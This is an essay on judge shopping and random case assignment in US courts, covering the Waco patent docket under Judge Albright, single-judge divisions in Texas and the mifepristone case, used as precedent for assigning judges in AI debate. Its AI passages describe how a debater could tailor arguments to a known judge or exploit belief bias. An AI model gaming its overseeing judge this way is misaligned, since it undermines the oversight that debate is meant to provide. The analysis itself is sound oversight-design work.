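# Judge Shopping and Random Case Assignment in Courts as Precedent for Assigning Judges to AI Debates

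## Judge shopping, random assignment and AI debate

Judge shopping means acting so that a case goes to a particular judge. Most federal trial courts in the United States guard against it by assigning judges through some kind of lottery, but lawyers have used gaps in the lottery in patent suits and in challenges to national policy. AI safety researchers face a related problem with AI debate, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Somebody has to settle who the judge will be and what the debaters may know about the judge in advance, and courts have dealt with both questions for much longer.

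A lawsuit from early 2023 illustrates the practice. Texas and its co-plaintiffs sued the Department of Homeland Security over a programme that let migrants with a U.S. sponsor fly in and enter on parole, a temporary permission. They filed in Victoria, a small city southwest of Houston, where new civil cases went to one judge, Drew Tipton. At a hearing that February, Tipton asked the state's lawyer why Texas had come to Victoria (*Motion Hearing*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2023). "Because of our experience with you," the lawyer answered, adding that his office knew how Tipton ran a courtroom and could prepare more efficiently than for a judge drawn at random.

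The government wanted the case moved, but Tipton kept it. The government's lawyer counted 28 such suits by Texas in two years, 18 of them filed where the judge was certain and ten where Texas could make a very good guess. More than half of the roughly 2,700 sponsors with approved applications lived in Houston, and none lived in Victoria. The lawyer told Tipton several times that the government expected a fair trial from him, and said the problem was how the pattern of filings looked.

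### How an address comes to pick a judge

Congress has divided the federal trial courts into 94 districts. Many districts are split into divisions, each with its own courthouse, and the original reason was mostly distance. When Texas joined the Union in 1845, it formed a single district with one judge, who held court at Galveston (McConnell, 2025, *Single-Minded Criticism of Single-Judge Divisions*). One courthouse on the Gulf coast could hardly serve a state that large.

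Divisions also keep juries and judges local. Federal courts treat jury duty as a burden that should not fall on a community with no stake in the dispute. Some courts make special arrangements to match judges with places. Under the Akron plan in northern Ohio, the judge in Akron could swap a case from outside Akron for an Akron case that a Cleveland judge had drawn.

Those reasons carry less weight in a suit like the one in Victoria. A challenge to a federal policy often has no jury and few witnesses, because the judge rules largely on the agency's written record. *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (U.S. Courts, 2024) reports that a committee of the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, observed that a nearby courthouse matters less when the ruling may reach a whole state or the nation. That year the Conference adopted a policy favouring the random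 draw of a judge from the whole district in such cases. Tipton cited the absence of a jury as a reason why hearing the case in Victoria would burden nobody there, but it is equally a reason why Victoria had no special claim to the case.

Several rules together give the plaintiff this control. The federal venue statute, which governs where a suit may be filed, lets a plaintiff sue the national government in the district where the plaintiff resides, provided the case does not involve land. Courts have held that a state resides everywhere inside its borders, so Texas can choose any district in Texas. Plaintiffs once also had to show a connection to the particular division within the district, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1988, as the Brennan Center explains in *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025). Some districts still impose it themselves, but many do not. Each court then issues an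 order assigning cases to its judges. If that order sends all or nearly all of a division's cases to one judge, the division is called a single-judge division, and a plaintiff who files there effectively chooses the judge.

Single-judge divisions are fairly common. In *Constitutional Case Assignment*, Macfarlane (2024) read every local rule and general order on assignment in three districts and found four single-judge divisions in the Western District of Texas alone, including Waco, which had drawn a very large number of patent suits.

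### Who divides the work, and whether anyone has a right to a draw

Under 28 U.S.C. § 137, a court with more than one judge divides its work among them under its own rules and orders. The chief judge makes sure the judges follow these and assigns any cases they don't cover. If the judges cannot agree on rules, a council of judges from the surrounding region makes them. Congress has changed this law little since 1948. A 2018 amendment requires random assignment, but only for certain disputes over licence fees for the public performance of music.

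So a court that assigns cases randomly does so by its own choice, but that choice is not the chief judge's alone. Macfarlane describes a dispute in Utah, where the district's two judges could not agree on how to divide cases in 1958 and the regional council imposed an even, random split. When one of them stepped back from full-time work in 1971, the chief judge, Willis Ritter, announced new rules and reassigned his colleague's cases, some of them to himself. A litigant objected, and the federal appeals court for the region overruled him, holding that the judges are jointly responsible for dividing the work. Macfarlane also found that most exceptions to random assignment are made by a chief judge's general order, without the public comment and majority vote that a formal local rule needs, and argues that some of these orders may be invalid for that reason.

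Litigants who have claimed a right to a randomly assigned judge have lost. The leading decision is Keith (1984), in *Sinito v. United States*. Charles Sinito, convicted of racketeering, argued that a clerk's mistake in an earlier case had thrown off the sequence of assignments and sent him to the wrong judge. The appeals court held that a defendant has no right to a particular judge or to a random draw. It described assignment rules as internal housekeeping, and said that a defendant who shows the court broke them must also show that the breach caused some harm. The court worried that, on Sinito's theory, one clerk's mistake would put nearly every later judgment in doubt. In 2013, another appeals court stated that a party has "no due process right to random case assignment".

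These rulings leave open the harder question of whether one side may choose the judge, which came up in the boxer Mike Tyson's appeal. Each of six criminal judges in Indianapolis presided over a separate grand jury, and the prosecutor's choice of grand jury also determined the trial judge. Posner (1995), in *Tyson v. Trigg*, called the practice "unsightly" and assumed that a law letting federal prosecutors name their judges would raise "profound issues" of due process. Tyson still lost, because his lawyers had never found out why the prosecutor went to that grand jury, which might have been chance or the shortest queue, and because a federal court reviewing a state conviction cannot announce new constitutional rules. The court never decided whether a deliberate choice would have been lawful, so the case is weaker authority for the practice than it first appears.

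*United States v. Pearson* (Henry, 2000) dealt with a similar complaint, in which a defendant alleged that prosecutors had reordered the names on an indictment because the clerk's office assigned the case to the first-named defendant's judge. The appeals court affirmed his convictions. Some state courts have been stricter. In 1989, Louisiana's supreme court held that fundamental fairness forbids giving either party the power to choose the judge, and it called for random or rotating assignment (UNC School of Government, *Revisiting Simeon v. Hardin*).

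### Forum shopping and judge shopping

Lawyers distinguish judge shopping from forum shopping, which is suing in a particular court because one expects it to be favourable. Most of them consider forum shopping ordinary advocacy. Venue law gives plaintiffs a choice, and it would be odd to blame them for using it. The federal appeals court that covers Texas wrote in 1983 that the motive for the choice ordinarily doesn't matter, whether the plaintiff wants a faster docket, more generous jurors or friendlier law.

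That passage also includes a judge whom the plaintiff thinks likely to rule the right way. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk relied on it in *Utah v. Walsh* (N.D. Tex. 2023), when he refused to transfer a suit by 26 states from his single-judge division in Amarillo. The law therefore separates the two practices less clearly than their names suggest.

Forum shopping is accepted while judge shopping is condemned because forum shopping still leaves the choice of judge partly to chance. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for random assignment, compares forum shopping to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random panel, and judge shopping to a prosecutor choosing the jurors personally. A plaintiff who picks a friendly region still has to draw from its judges, and may well draw one appointed by the other party's president. That uncertainty gives the plaintiff reason to moderate the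 claims so that several different judges could accept them, whereas a plaintiff who has picked the judge can write for that judge alone.

Mead makes a more general objection in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*. Courts are supposed to apply legal principles neutrally, and a litigant who selects the judge is betting on the judge's personality. Posner's opinion in the Tyson case explains that trial judges have a good deal of discretion, and that their background and values shape how they use it. He thought most judges try hard to correct for bias, with considerable success, but that a party who can pick one judge out of six may still gain a subtle advantage on close questions.

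Senator McConnell, a Republican, rejects the criticism. He points out that one-judge courts are as old as the federal judiciary, and he suspects that the Democrats who want cases assigned at random across a whole district simply distrust certain judges. He is right about the history, but I doubt it does much to settle the dispute.

Texas had only one federal judge in 1845, so plaintiffs had no choice of judge, but a plaintiff today can avoid all but one of the district's judges by filing in Victoria.

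The judge's views still matter under a lottery. The legal scholar Adam Samaha, who defends random assignment, accepts that it partly randomizes who wins. But it takes away the parties' control over which judge they get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, which has drawn judges by lot for more than fifty years, says the aim is that nobody should be able to manipulate the system to determine in advance which judge will get a case.

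### AI debate

Developers can train an AI system by having people judge its behaviour, but this fails when the task is too complicated for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training systems through a game instead. Two AI systems, the debaters, see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing the game repeatedly. After training, the system can give its opening answer without holding the debate.

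The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation, and one says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the debaters disagree, and doesn't have to survey every possible destination.

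Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be the judge, a procedure that can make only quick checks, and q the question. Alone, the judge can compute H(q). With two debaters, the judge can settle claims of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x convinces the judge whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further round extends this alternation of ∃ and ∀. With enough rounds and optimal play by both debaters, a suitable judge of this kind could decide any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach it.

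H is a single fixed judge in that formula, and which argument wins depends on H. This may do little harm when the question is factual, because competent judges should reach the same answer and a researcher with an answer key can identify the incompetent ones. The vacation example is only partly factual. How long it takes to get a passport is a fact, but whether warm beaches are better than cool mountains depends on the judge, and two careful judges can disagree without either being wrong.

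Questions of strategy have a similar problem. If a company asks whether to settle a dispute or fight it, the result may take years to arrive, and the company never sees how the other option would have turned out. Without a known correct answer, an observer cannot easily tell whether good arguments persuaded the judge or the judge already agreed. Choosing the judge can then come close to choosing the answer. In training, the choice of judge would also affect how the debaters argue in later debates, because they learn from the verdicts.

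Irving and colleagues thought that someone who trusted debate on simple pictures could still easily doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. They also worried about belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. One remedy they suggested was a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether lying is harder than telling the truth when statements are not easy to check. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews early experiments, which gave mixed results even on questions with known answers.

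### Three powers over the judge

People who argue about judge shopping often confuse three powers: choosing the judge, knowing who the judge is before arguing, and getting another judge after an unwelcome assignment.

Texas chose its judge by filing in Victoria. Whoever sets up an AI debate can likewise choose its judge, unless a rule prevents it.

When random assignment works, a plaintiff can't choose the judge, but may still learn the judge's name before writing most of the arguments, and can then tailor them to that judge's known views. An AI debater could also tailor its arguments if its instructions named the judge or if it could recognise the judge from earlier debates.

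A plaintiff who dislikes the randomly assigned judge may drop the suit and file it again, hoping to get a different one. Trial courts in Texas may send such a case back to the original judge, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted in *Utah v. Walsh*. In an AI debate, the equivalent of refiling is to cancel the session once the judge is named and start a new one.

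## Patent cases in Waco before and after random assignment

Patent suits in Waco, Texas, provide the clearest evidence of what happens when a court takes away the plaintiff's choice of judge. For almost four years, anyone with a patent to enforce could get Judge Alan Albright by filing there. In July 2022 the court began assigning these cases to judges at random, and most plaintiffs stopped filing in Waco.

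### A judge who invited patent suits

Albright had litigated intellectual property cases for nearly two decades and lived in Austin when he became a federal judge in September 2018. He chose to sit in Waco, where the courthouse had no judge. That made Waco a single-judge division, and he received every civil case filed there.

Albright then let patent lawyers know that he wanted their cases. He spoke at patent law conferences, on law firms' webcasts and at dinners hosted by companies that value patents (Gugliuzza and Anderson, *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, 2024). *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) counts about 17 patent suits a quarter in the whole Western District in the year before he arrived, including three in Waco. Over the next three years the district took in about 140 a quarter, almost all of them assigned to Albright. In 2021, one in four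 patent suits in the United States was filed in Waco.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2017, a patent owner can sue an American company only in its state of incorporation or in a district where it has a regular place of business. Waco has no large technology industry, but it shares the Western District with Austin, where nearly every big technology company has an office. An office anywhere in the district was enough to bring a company before the judge in Waco.

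### What plaintiffs found there

A company accused of infringing a patent often argues that the patent office should never have granted it. The company can make this argument in court or before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the patent office. The Board needs about 18 months for a review, and it has often refused to begin one when a court was due to try the case first. Albright's standing order for patent cases aimed at a trial within roughly 18 months. A defendant in Waco could therefore lose its chance at a Board review because the trial date was early.

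Patent lawyers also believed that Albright seldom stayed (paused) a case to wait for the Board, seldom threw out a patent early for covering something that can't be patented, and disliked sending cases to other districts.

The record on transfers supports them. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, the appeals court for patent cases overturned more than twenty of his refusals to transfer cases. It used writs of mandamus, extraordinary orders that a higher court can issue before a case is over. Over roughly the same period, according to Gugliuzza and Anderson, all the other federal appeals courts together granted one mandamus petition about venue.

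All this made a case in Waco expensive to defend, even for a company with a good defence. About 80% of the suits there before July 2022 came from non-practising entities, firms that own patents but make no products. According to Gugliuzza and Anderson, many of these firms aim to spend as little as possible, avoid an early dismissal, and settle. The settlement often costs less than a full defence, so even a defendant who expects to win may pay it.

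### Forum selling

It is odd for a federal judge to want patent cases, because they are hard and the judge has a fixed salary and a job for life. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) suggest that some judges want more cases of a certain kind, perhaps for prestige, for the local economy or, where judges face elections, to keep their seats. Because the plaintiff alone decides where to sue, these judges have to please plaintiffs to get more cases. Most judges may have no such wish, but one or two are enough, because plaintiffs from all over the country will go to them. Klerman and Reilly call this forum selling, though they don't mean the name to imply corruption.

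Gugliuzza and Anderson add some less worldly motives, such as curiosity and firm views about what the law should be. Albright has said he likes learning about new technologies. Curiosity is a harmless reason to want patent cases, but a judge who acts on it must still offer plaintiffs something to keep them filing in his court.

Judges can do much of this without review by the appeals courts. Trial judges have wide discretion over schedules and stays, and a party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, but most patent cases settle before then. Klerman and Reilly suspect that these limits on review encourage strategic behaviour by judges who want cases.

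They contrast this with contracts, in which two companies often agree in advance on the court that will hear any dispute. Both have to accept the choice, so a court that wants their business has to appeal to both. New York attracted such cases by creating a commercial division with expert judges and efficient procedures. Competition between courts can therefore do good when both sides choose, but it tends to go wrong when only one does. Similarly, if the developer of one debater in an AI debate could pick the judge from several AI models, the suppliers of those models would have a reason to build judges that this developer likes.

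One objection is that most courts may favour defendants too much, so a few courts that favour plaintiffs would correct for this. Klerman and Reilly reply that most commentators think patent protection is already too strong. A reader who disagrees about patents can reject that reply, but it would still be a strange coincidence if the rules that attract the most plaintiffs also struck the right balance.

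Forum selling depends on judge shopping. A judge's fast schedule gives a plaintiff little reason to file in a court where another judge will probably get the case, so changing the assignment rule is an obvious way to curb forum selling.

### The order of July 2022

In November 2021 two senators, Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy, complained to Chief Justice John Roberts about the concentration of patent suits in Waco. In his annual report on the federal courts, Roberts promised a review. Before any legislation appeared, the Western District's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, issued an order on 25 July 2022 to assign new patent cases filed in Waco at random among twelve of the district's judges. The twelve included Albright and some judges who sat as far away as El Paso. The order covered only patent cases, so a plaintiff with another kind of civil suit could still file in Waco and be sure of getting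 Albright. The order lapsed in mid-December, and the next chief judge, Alia Moses, renewed it the following day.

Ganglmair and colleagues treated the order as a natural experiment. They compared the number of patent suits filed each month in the Western District with the numbers in other districts, 79 in all, from July 2017 to October 2023. This method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates how much filings changed in the Western District beyond any change elsewhere in the same months.

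Before the order, Albright received every patent case filed in Waco. Afterwards, he received an average of 11% of each month's new cases that were unrelated to earlier ones. The district had been getting about 76 patent suits a month, and the order reduced that by about 54, or 71%. Suits by non-practising entities fell by 72%.

The published margins of error on these figures are so small that they are hard to believe, since only one district changed its rule. But a second method gives a similar answer. Compared with an artificial court built from the ten next most popular patent districts, the Western District's filings fell by roughly 68%. A burst of suits in June 2022, just before the order, came largely from one firm, IP Edge. Without that firm's suits, the fall is 48 a month.

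A more serious qualification is that the 71% may overstate the fall in total filings. When a plaintiff already had a case pending over the same patent, the court's related-case rule sent the new suit to the same judge without a random draw. Ganglmair and colleagues excluded these suits because chance had not assigned them, but they did so only from 25 July 2022 onwards. The figure of 76 a month before that date appears to include every patent suit.

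Others who counted all the patent filings found a smaller change. According to Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize*, plaintiffs filed 863 patent suits in 2022 in the district, which remained the most popular patent court in the country. Albright got 668 of them. His share fell from above 90% in the first half of the year to 38% in August, still several times what an even draw would give him. The patent-risk company RPX found in *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* that filings rebounded after an initial drop.

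Ganglmair and colleagues expected the related suits to decline as the old cases closed. In May 2024, Moses made it harder for plaintiffs to get a particular judge by citing a related case, according to Patent Progress' *New Case-Assignment Order Marks Next Step in Curbing Judge Shopping in Texas* (2024).

Helmers and Love also had funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are frequent targets of patent suits. Ganglmair's money came from Germany's public research foundation. The trade group's funding is a reason to look closely at choices such as how the study treats related suits, though the study also plots filings with those suits included. A version of the study, *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), has since appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Its abstract reports the same main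 findings, but the figures given here come from the December 2024 version.

### What a favourable judge is worth

Ganglmair and colleagues also built a small model of the plaintiff's decision. Let ω be the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial and W the prize. A plaintiff who loses may lose the patent as well, with probability μ, and with it future licence income worth N. The two sides' legal costs are c_P and c_D. A trial is then worth

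π = ωW − (1 − ω)μN − c_P

to the plaintiff. Before trial, one side, picked by a coin toss, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The expected settlement comes to

S = ωW − (1 − ω)μN/2 + (c_D − c_P)/2.

Albright matters in this model only because he lowers μ, the risk that the patent is invalidated. In the paper's example, the prize in Waco is 1, the chance of winning is 1/2, the loss from invalidation is 2 and each side's costs are 1/4. The risk μ is 1/8 if Albright hears the case and 1/4 if any other judge does.

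Before the order, a suit in Waco is then worth 1/2 − 1/16 = 0.4375. Another district might offer a bigger prize, W_H, because it has a richer defendant or friendlier jurors. But the patent is at greater risk there, and moving costs 1/20, so the suit is worth W_H/2 − 0.125 − 0.05. The two values are equal when W_H is 1.225, so a plaintiff would turn down a prize up to 22.5% larger to stay with Albright.

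Now suppose the plaintiff has only a one-in-ten chance of drawing him. The average risk of invalidation in Waco rises to 0.2375, the suit there is worth 0.38125, and the break-even prize elsewhere falls to 1.1125. The plaintiff will give up only 11.25% to file in Waco.

In this model, the lottery halved Waco's total attraction from 22.5 points to 11.25, and cut the part due to Albright from 12.5 points to 1.25. The other 10 points come from the cost of moving, which has nothing to do with the judge. The attraction of a favourable judge shrinks in exact proportion to the chance of getting that judge, which is the argument for a probability cap, an upper limit on any one judge's chance of receiving a case. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have set the limit at 25%, which here would reduce Albright's part to about 3 points. A cap would work the same way in AI debates, as long as the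 benefit of a favourable judge depends only on how likely a debater is to get one.

In the model, a suit can also disappear instead of moving to another court. A defendant will pay to settle only if the plaintiff would otherwise go to trial. If losing the patent would cost its owner 3 instead of 2, a trial with Albright as the judge is worth 1/16 to the owner, so the threat to go to trial is credible. With a one-in-ten chance of drawing him, a trial is worth about −0.11, and the defendant can ignore the threat. Suing in another district helps only if the prize there is at least a quarter larger. The owner of a valuable but vulnerable patent who would sue in Waco if guaranteed Albright might therefore not sue at all under random assignment.

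The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but some of the data are consistent with the pattern they illustrate. The patents that owners asserted in Waco after the order belonged to smaller international families, which suggests lower value. Their applicants had also made fewer requests to reopen the patent office's examination, which the paper interprets as a sign of sturdier patents. Other indicators showed no clear pattern, and large non-practising entities made up a larger share of the plaintiffs who stayed, even though they should have found it easiest to sue elsewhere.

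The studies agree less about how many suits disappeared altogether. *Welcome to Waco!* (Helmers and Love, 2025) estimated that about a third of the new suits after Albright's arrival would not have been filed without him, and that the rest would have gone to other courts. The later study found no clear increase in other districts after July 2022, including the Eastern District of Texas. If two-thirds of the missing 54 suits a month had moved, other districts would have gained about 36 a month on top of fewer than 230, which ought to be noticeable.

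Ganglmair and colleagues conclude from their graphs that most of the missing suits were no longer filed anywhere, yet in a footnote they call the one-third estimate a reasonable assumption for this period too. These claims contradict each other, but either one implies that hundreds of suits had been filed only because plaintiffs were guaranteed a particular judge.

### Cases that reached Albright by chance

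While plaintiffs could choose Albright, nobody could separate his effect on a case from the effect of the plaintiffs who chose him. After the order, new Waco cases went to judges at random, so comparing his cases with his colleagues' is fairer. Ganglmair and colleagues had 198 such cases, many of which had not gone far when they collected their data. The table gives their averages, with the number of cases for each in brackets.

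| Outcome | Albright | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant asked for a transfer | 8.8% (34) | 6.7% (164) |
| Defendant asked for a stay during patent office review | 0% (34) | 1.8% (164) |
| Defendant argued that the subject matter was unpatentable | 0% (34) | 2.4% (164) |
| Ended cases that settled | 84.6% (26) | 87.3% (150) |
| Days from filing to scheduled hearing on the patent's terms | 343 (11) | 395 (24) |
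| Days from filing to scheduled trial | 718 (11) | 856 (16) |
| Days from filing to settlement | 214 (22) | 135 (131) |

The best-supported difference is speed. Among suits filed in the same month, Albright scheduled trials an estimated 212 days sooner than his colleagues and hearings on the patent's terms 100 days sooner. The simple difference in average scheduled time to trial is smaller, at 138 days. Only 27 cases had a trial date, and scheduled dates can slip. Still, the faster schedules are consistent with his standing order and almost identical to those he set before July 2022, when his average scheduled time to trial was 713 days across 279 cases.

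The findings about motions are much weaker than they sound. The paper reports that defendants before Albright were significantly less likely to ask for a stay or to challenge the subject matter of the patent, presumably because they expected him to refuse. But there were only three requests for a stay and four challenges, all before other judges. If the four challenges had been distributed at random among the 198 cases, there would have been about a 47% chance that none fell in Albright's 34. For the three stay requests, the chance is 57%. The lawyers' beliefs about Albright may well be right, but seven motions are too few to confirm them.

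The study found no reliable difference in how often cases settled or how long they took to settle. Settled cases assigned to Albright took longer on average, but among suits filed in the same month the gap is smaller and can't be distinguished from noise.

Albright's 34 cases are 17% of the sample, which raises a question about the draw. His monthly share averaged only 11%, and an even draw among ten to twelve judges would have given him 17 to 20 cases. Averaging by month gives a quiet month as much weight as a busy one, which may explain part of the gap between 11% and 17%. The sorting may also have missed some related suits. A comparison of his cases with the others on 21 characteristics of the parties and patents showed only one marginal difference, in the size of the defendant, so the comparison between judges looks reasonably fair despite his unexpectedly high count.

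### An even record at trial

Albright oversaw 55 patent trials in his time on the bench, and patent owners and accused infringers won nearly equal numbers, which surprised many lawyers, according to Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?*. If Albright favoured patent owners, one might expect them to have won most of their trials in Waco. In an earlier tally by Gugliuzza and Anderson, which runs to May 2023, patent owners won 11 of 21 jury trials. By contrast, the *New York Times* reported in 2006 that patent owners were winning 78% of trials in Marshall, the East Texas town that was the centre of patent litigation before Waco.

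An even split is weak evidence that a court is neutral. The two sides tend to settle when the likely result is obvious, so the cases that get to trial are mostly close ones, whoever the judge is. Juries, not Albright, reached the 21 verdicts. Counting wins also ignores their size, and an even chance of winning is worth a lot when the award could be $2 billion. Juries in Waco awarded one patent owner, VLSI, about $2.2 billion from Intel in 2021 and $949 million in 2022, although an appeals court later reversed the larger judgment in part.

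Plaintiffs mainly wanted a stronger position in settlement talks, and few wanted a trial. Waco received more than 2,000 patent suits in Albright's first three years, so fewer than 3% can have ended in one of his 55 trials. A defendant in Waco faced an early trial, a smaller chance of help from the patent office and little hope of getting the case moved, and could expect to spend heavily before any judge or jury considered whether the patent was valid.

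In the model, Albright doesn't change the plaintiff's chance of winning, which stays at one half. But with a prize of 1 in either place and no cost of moving, a suit settles for 0.4375 before him and 0.375 before another judge, so the plaintiff gets a sixth more by settling before Albright.

Nobody has been able to check the model's prediction of larger settlement payments, because settlement terms are usually confidential. The model doesn't predict more frequent settlements, so finding no difference in how often cases settled doesn't count against it. The best evidence is that plaintiffs came to Waco when they could be sure of getting Albright, and most of them stopped filing new cases there when they couldn't. This matters for testing AI judges for favouritism, because a judge's record of wins and losses can look balanced while one side gains a good deal from having that judge.

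### Other litigants

A judge with hundreds of patent cases has less time for other cases. In Waco, people with ordinary civil disputes had no other judge to go to. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite *Forum Crowding*, a 2024 article by Narechania, Kisch and Scoville, which examined districts that fill up with one type of case. Judges there moved through their dockets more quickly, and appeals courts reversed them more often. Judge shopping can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with the suits that crowd the court.

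Spreading the cases out also had a drawback, because the lottery sent most new cases to judges with less patent experience and slower schedules. Albright knew patent law far better than most judges do, and some lawyers on both sides told Gugliuzza and Anderson that they liked his procedures and enthusiasm. To keep that expertise but remove the one-sided choice of judge, Gugliuzza and Anderson suggest a specialised patent trial court alongside the ordinary ones, with a right for defendants to move a case out of it. Plaintiffs would have reason to file there only if the court were fair enough that defendants would stay.

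Albright left the bench in August 2026 after nearly eight years and joined the law firm A&O Shearman as a partner on its intellectual property litigation team in Austin (Law360, *Judge Albright Joins A&O Shearman In Austin*). He had been a patent litigator before he became a judge, so the move hardly needs a special explanation, though Gugliuzza and Anderson had listed later careers among the reasons judges seek cases. By then he was no longer the leading patent judge in his district, according to Law360's *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?*, and lawyers disagreed about whether plaintiffs would keep filing there after he left.

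### Marshall

Marshall, a town of about 23,000 people in the Eastern District of Texas, attracted patent suits in this way before Waco did. Judge T. John Ward began moving patent cases along quickly there after he took the bench in 1999, and patent filings in the district rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 200 in 2006. Rodney Gilstrap, who took over in 2011, required defendants to ask permission before filing some of the motions that can end a case early.

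In 2015 plaintiffs filed more than 2,500 patent suits in the district, nearly half the national total, and 1,686 of them went to Gilstrap. Samsung, a frequent defendant, paid for an ice rink across the street from the courthouse.

The Supreme Court's 2017 venue decision reduced these suits more than any change in how the court assigned them. Many technology companies had no office in the mostly rural district, and Apple closed its two shops there to avoid having a place of business in it. By 2021 the district's share of the country's patent suits had fallen to about 10%.

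But a company that does have an office in the Eastern District can still end up before a judge the plaintiff chose. For most of the 2010s, Gilstrap received every patent case filed in Marshall. A December 2021 order, the latest that Gugliuzza and Anderson record, assigns him 90% of all civil cases filed there. To file there, a plaintiff only has to select "Marshall" in the court's electronic filing system. Under the Waco model, a judge whom plaintiffs have a 90% chance of getting keeps 90% of his attraction for them.

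## Policy lawsuits in the single-judge divisions of northern Texas

Patent owners went to Waco mostly to get better settlements, while states and advocacy groups have used single-judge divisions in northern Texas to block federal policies, often nationwide. In the best-known cases, conservatives sued the Biden administration, but in 2026 critics also faulted the federal government for taking cases there.

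Lawyers were choosing Texas judges this way long before the northern Texas lawsuits. James Ho, a judge on the federal appeals court that covers Texas, gives an example from the Eastern District in his April 2024 speech *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed*. Civil rights lawyers used to file in Tyler, where Judge William Wayne Justice heard every federal case. When a new judge took over some of Tyler's cases, the lawyers tried Sherman, and one of them, David Richards, wrote that he finally had to follow the judge to Paris, Texas.

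Conservative plaintiffs later found their own preferred judge in Reed O'Connor, whom George W. Bush appointed in 2007. In 2018 O'Connor struck down the entire Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and the Supreme Court reversed him 7–2. *Chief Judge O'Connor to Lead Northern District Court* (Shrake, 2025) says he has become the judge conservatives turn to. Donald Trump's appointments of Matthew Kacsmaryk in Amarillo and Wes Hendrix in Lubbock gave them two more judges to choose from.

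### Who gets the cases

The Northern District of Texas has seven divisions, and in five of them a plaintiff knows the judge before filing.

| Division | Who receives new civil cases |
|---|---|
| Amarillo | Kacsmaryk, the only district judge |
| Wichita Falls | O'Connor, the only district judge |
| Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo | Hendrix, 100% |
| Fort Worth | O'Connor 45%, Mark Pittman 45%, Terry Means 10% |
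| Dallas | Ten judges, none with more than 12%; O'Connor has 5% |

The entries for Amarillo and Wichita Falls come from the Northern District of Texas' *Appendices* (2026), which the court updated in September. The court assigns each civil case by random draw, according to the same document, but the draw for Amarillo includes only one judge.

The Fort Worth shares took effect in January 2023 under the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-347* (2022), and the Dallas shares in April 2026 under the court's *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026). Republican presidents appointed all three Fort Worth judges, so a plaintiff who files there can be sure of drawing a Republican appointee but can't be sure which one.

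The Northern District of Texas' *Second Amended Special Order No. 3-345* randomly divided Lubbock's civil cases between two judges, with 67% going to Hendrix and 33% to Sam Cummings, a senior judge. Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025) reports that an order of 31 December 2024 assigned all Lubbock cases to Hendrix. Nine months earlier, the Judicial Conference had recommended assigning policy cases randomly across the whole district, but the district declined to do so.

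O'Connor gets all of the cases filed in Wichita Falls, fewer than half in Fort Worth and one civil case in twenty in Dallas. He isn't ordinarily assigned cases in the district's other four divisions. Some press accounts overstate his share. KERA News, a public broadcaster in Dallas, wrote in a photo caption that nearly all of the district's cases go directly to him.

### The mifepristone case

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone, a drug doctors prescribe for medication abortions, in 2000. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion. Soon afterwards the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, a national anti-abortion group based in Tennessee, incorporated in Amarillo, and that November it sued the FDA there. The Brennan Center describes Kacsmaryk as a self-proclaimed opponent of abortion who had spent his earlier career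 on conservative Christian causes.

In April 2023 Kacsmaryk ruled that the FDA had not adequately reviewed the drug's safety, and he suspended the approval nationwide. The Supreme Court put his order on hold before it took effect. In June 2024 the justices unanimously threw the case out because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown that the FDA's decisions harmed them. The plaintiffs were doctors and groups who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug, and the FDA had not required them to do anything. The Court did not decide whether the safety review had been adequate.

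A group with no claim of its own got a nationwide order against a drug that had been on the market for more than twenty years. Ho would say the appeals system worked, and in this case it did. But this required an emergency order from the Supreme Court, and the final ruling came 14 months after Kacsmaryk's.

Ho also points out that the government never asked Kacsmaryk to transfer the case. That is a fair criticism of the government's lawyers, though a request would probably have failed. The judge the plaintiff chose decides whether to transfer the case, and the Brennan Center notes that such decisions are hard to appeal. Tipton refused to transfer the immigration suit in Victoria, and Kacsmaryk refused a transfer in *Utah v. Walsh*.

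Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wrote to the district's chief judge later that April. He asked the court to apply something like Waco's patent lottery to all civil cases, The Texas Lawbook reported.

The mifepristone dispute still returned to Amarillo, where Idaho, Kansas and Missouri knew how Kacsmaryk had ruled on nearly identical claims. In January 2025 he let the three states continue the suit, although their claims had no particular connection to his court and Texas had already banned medication abortion.

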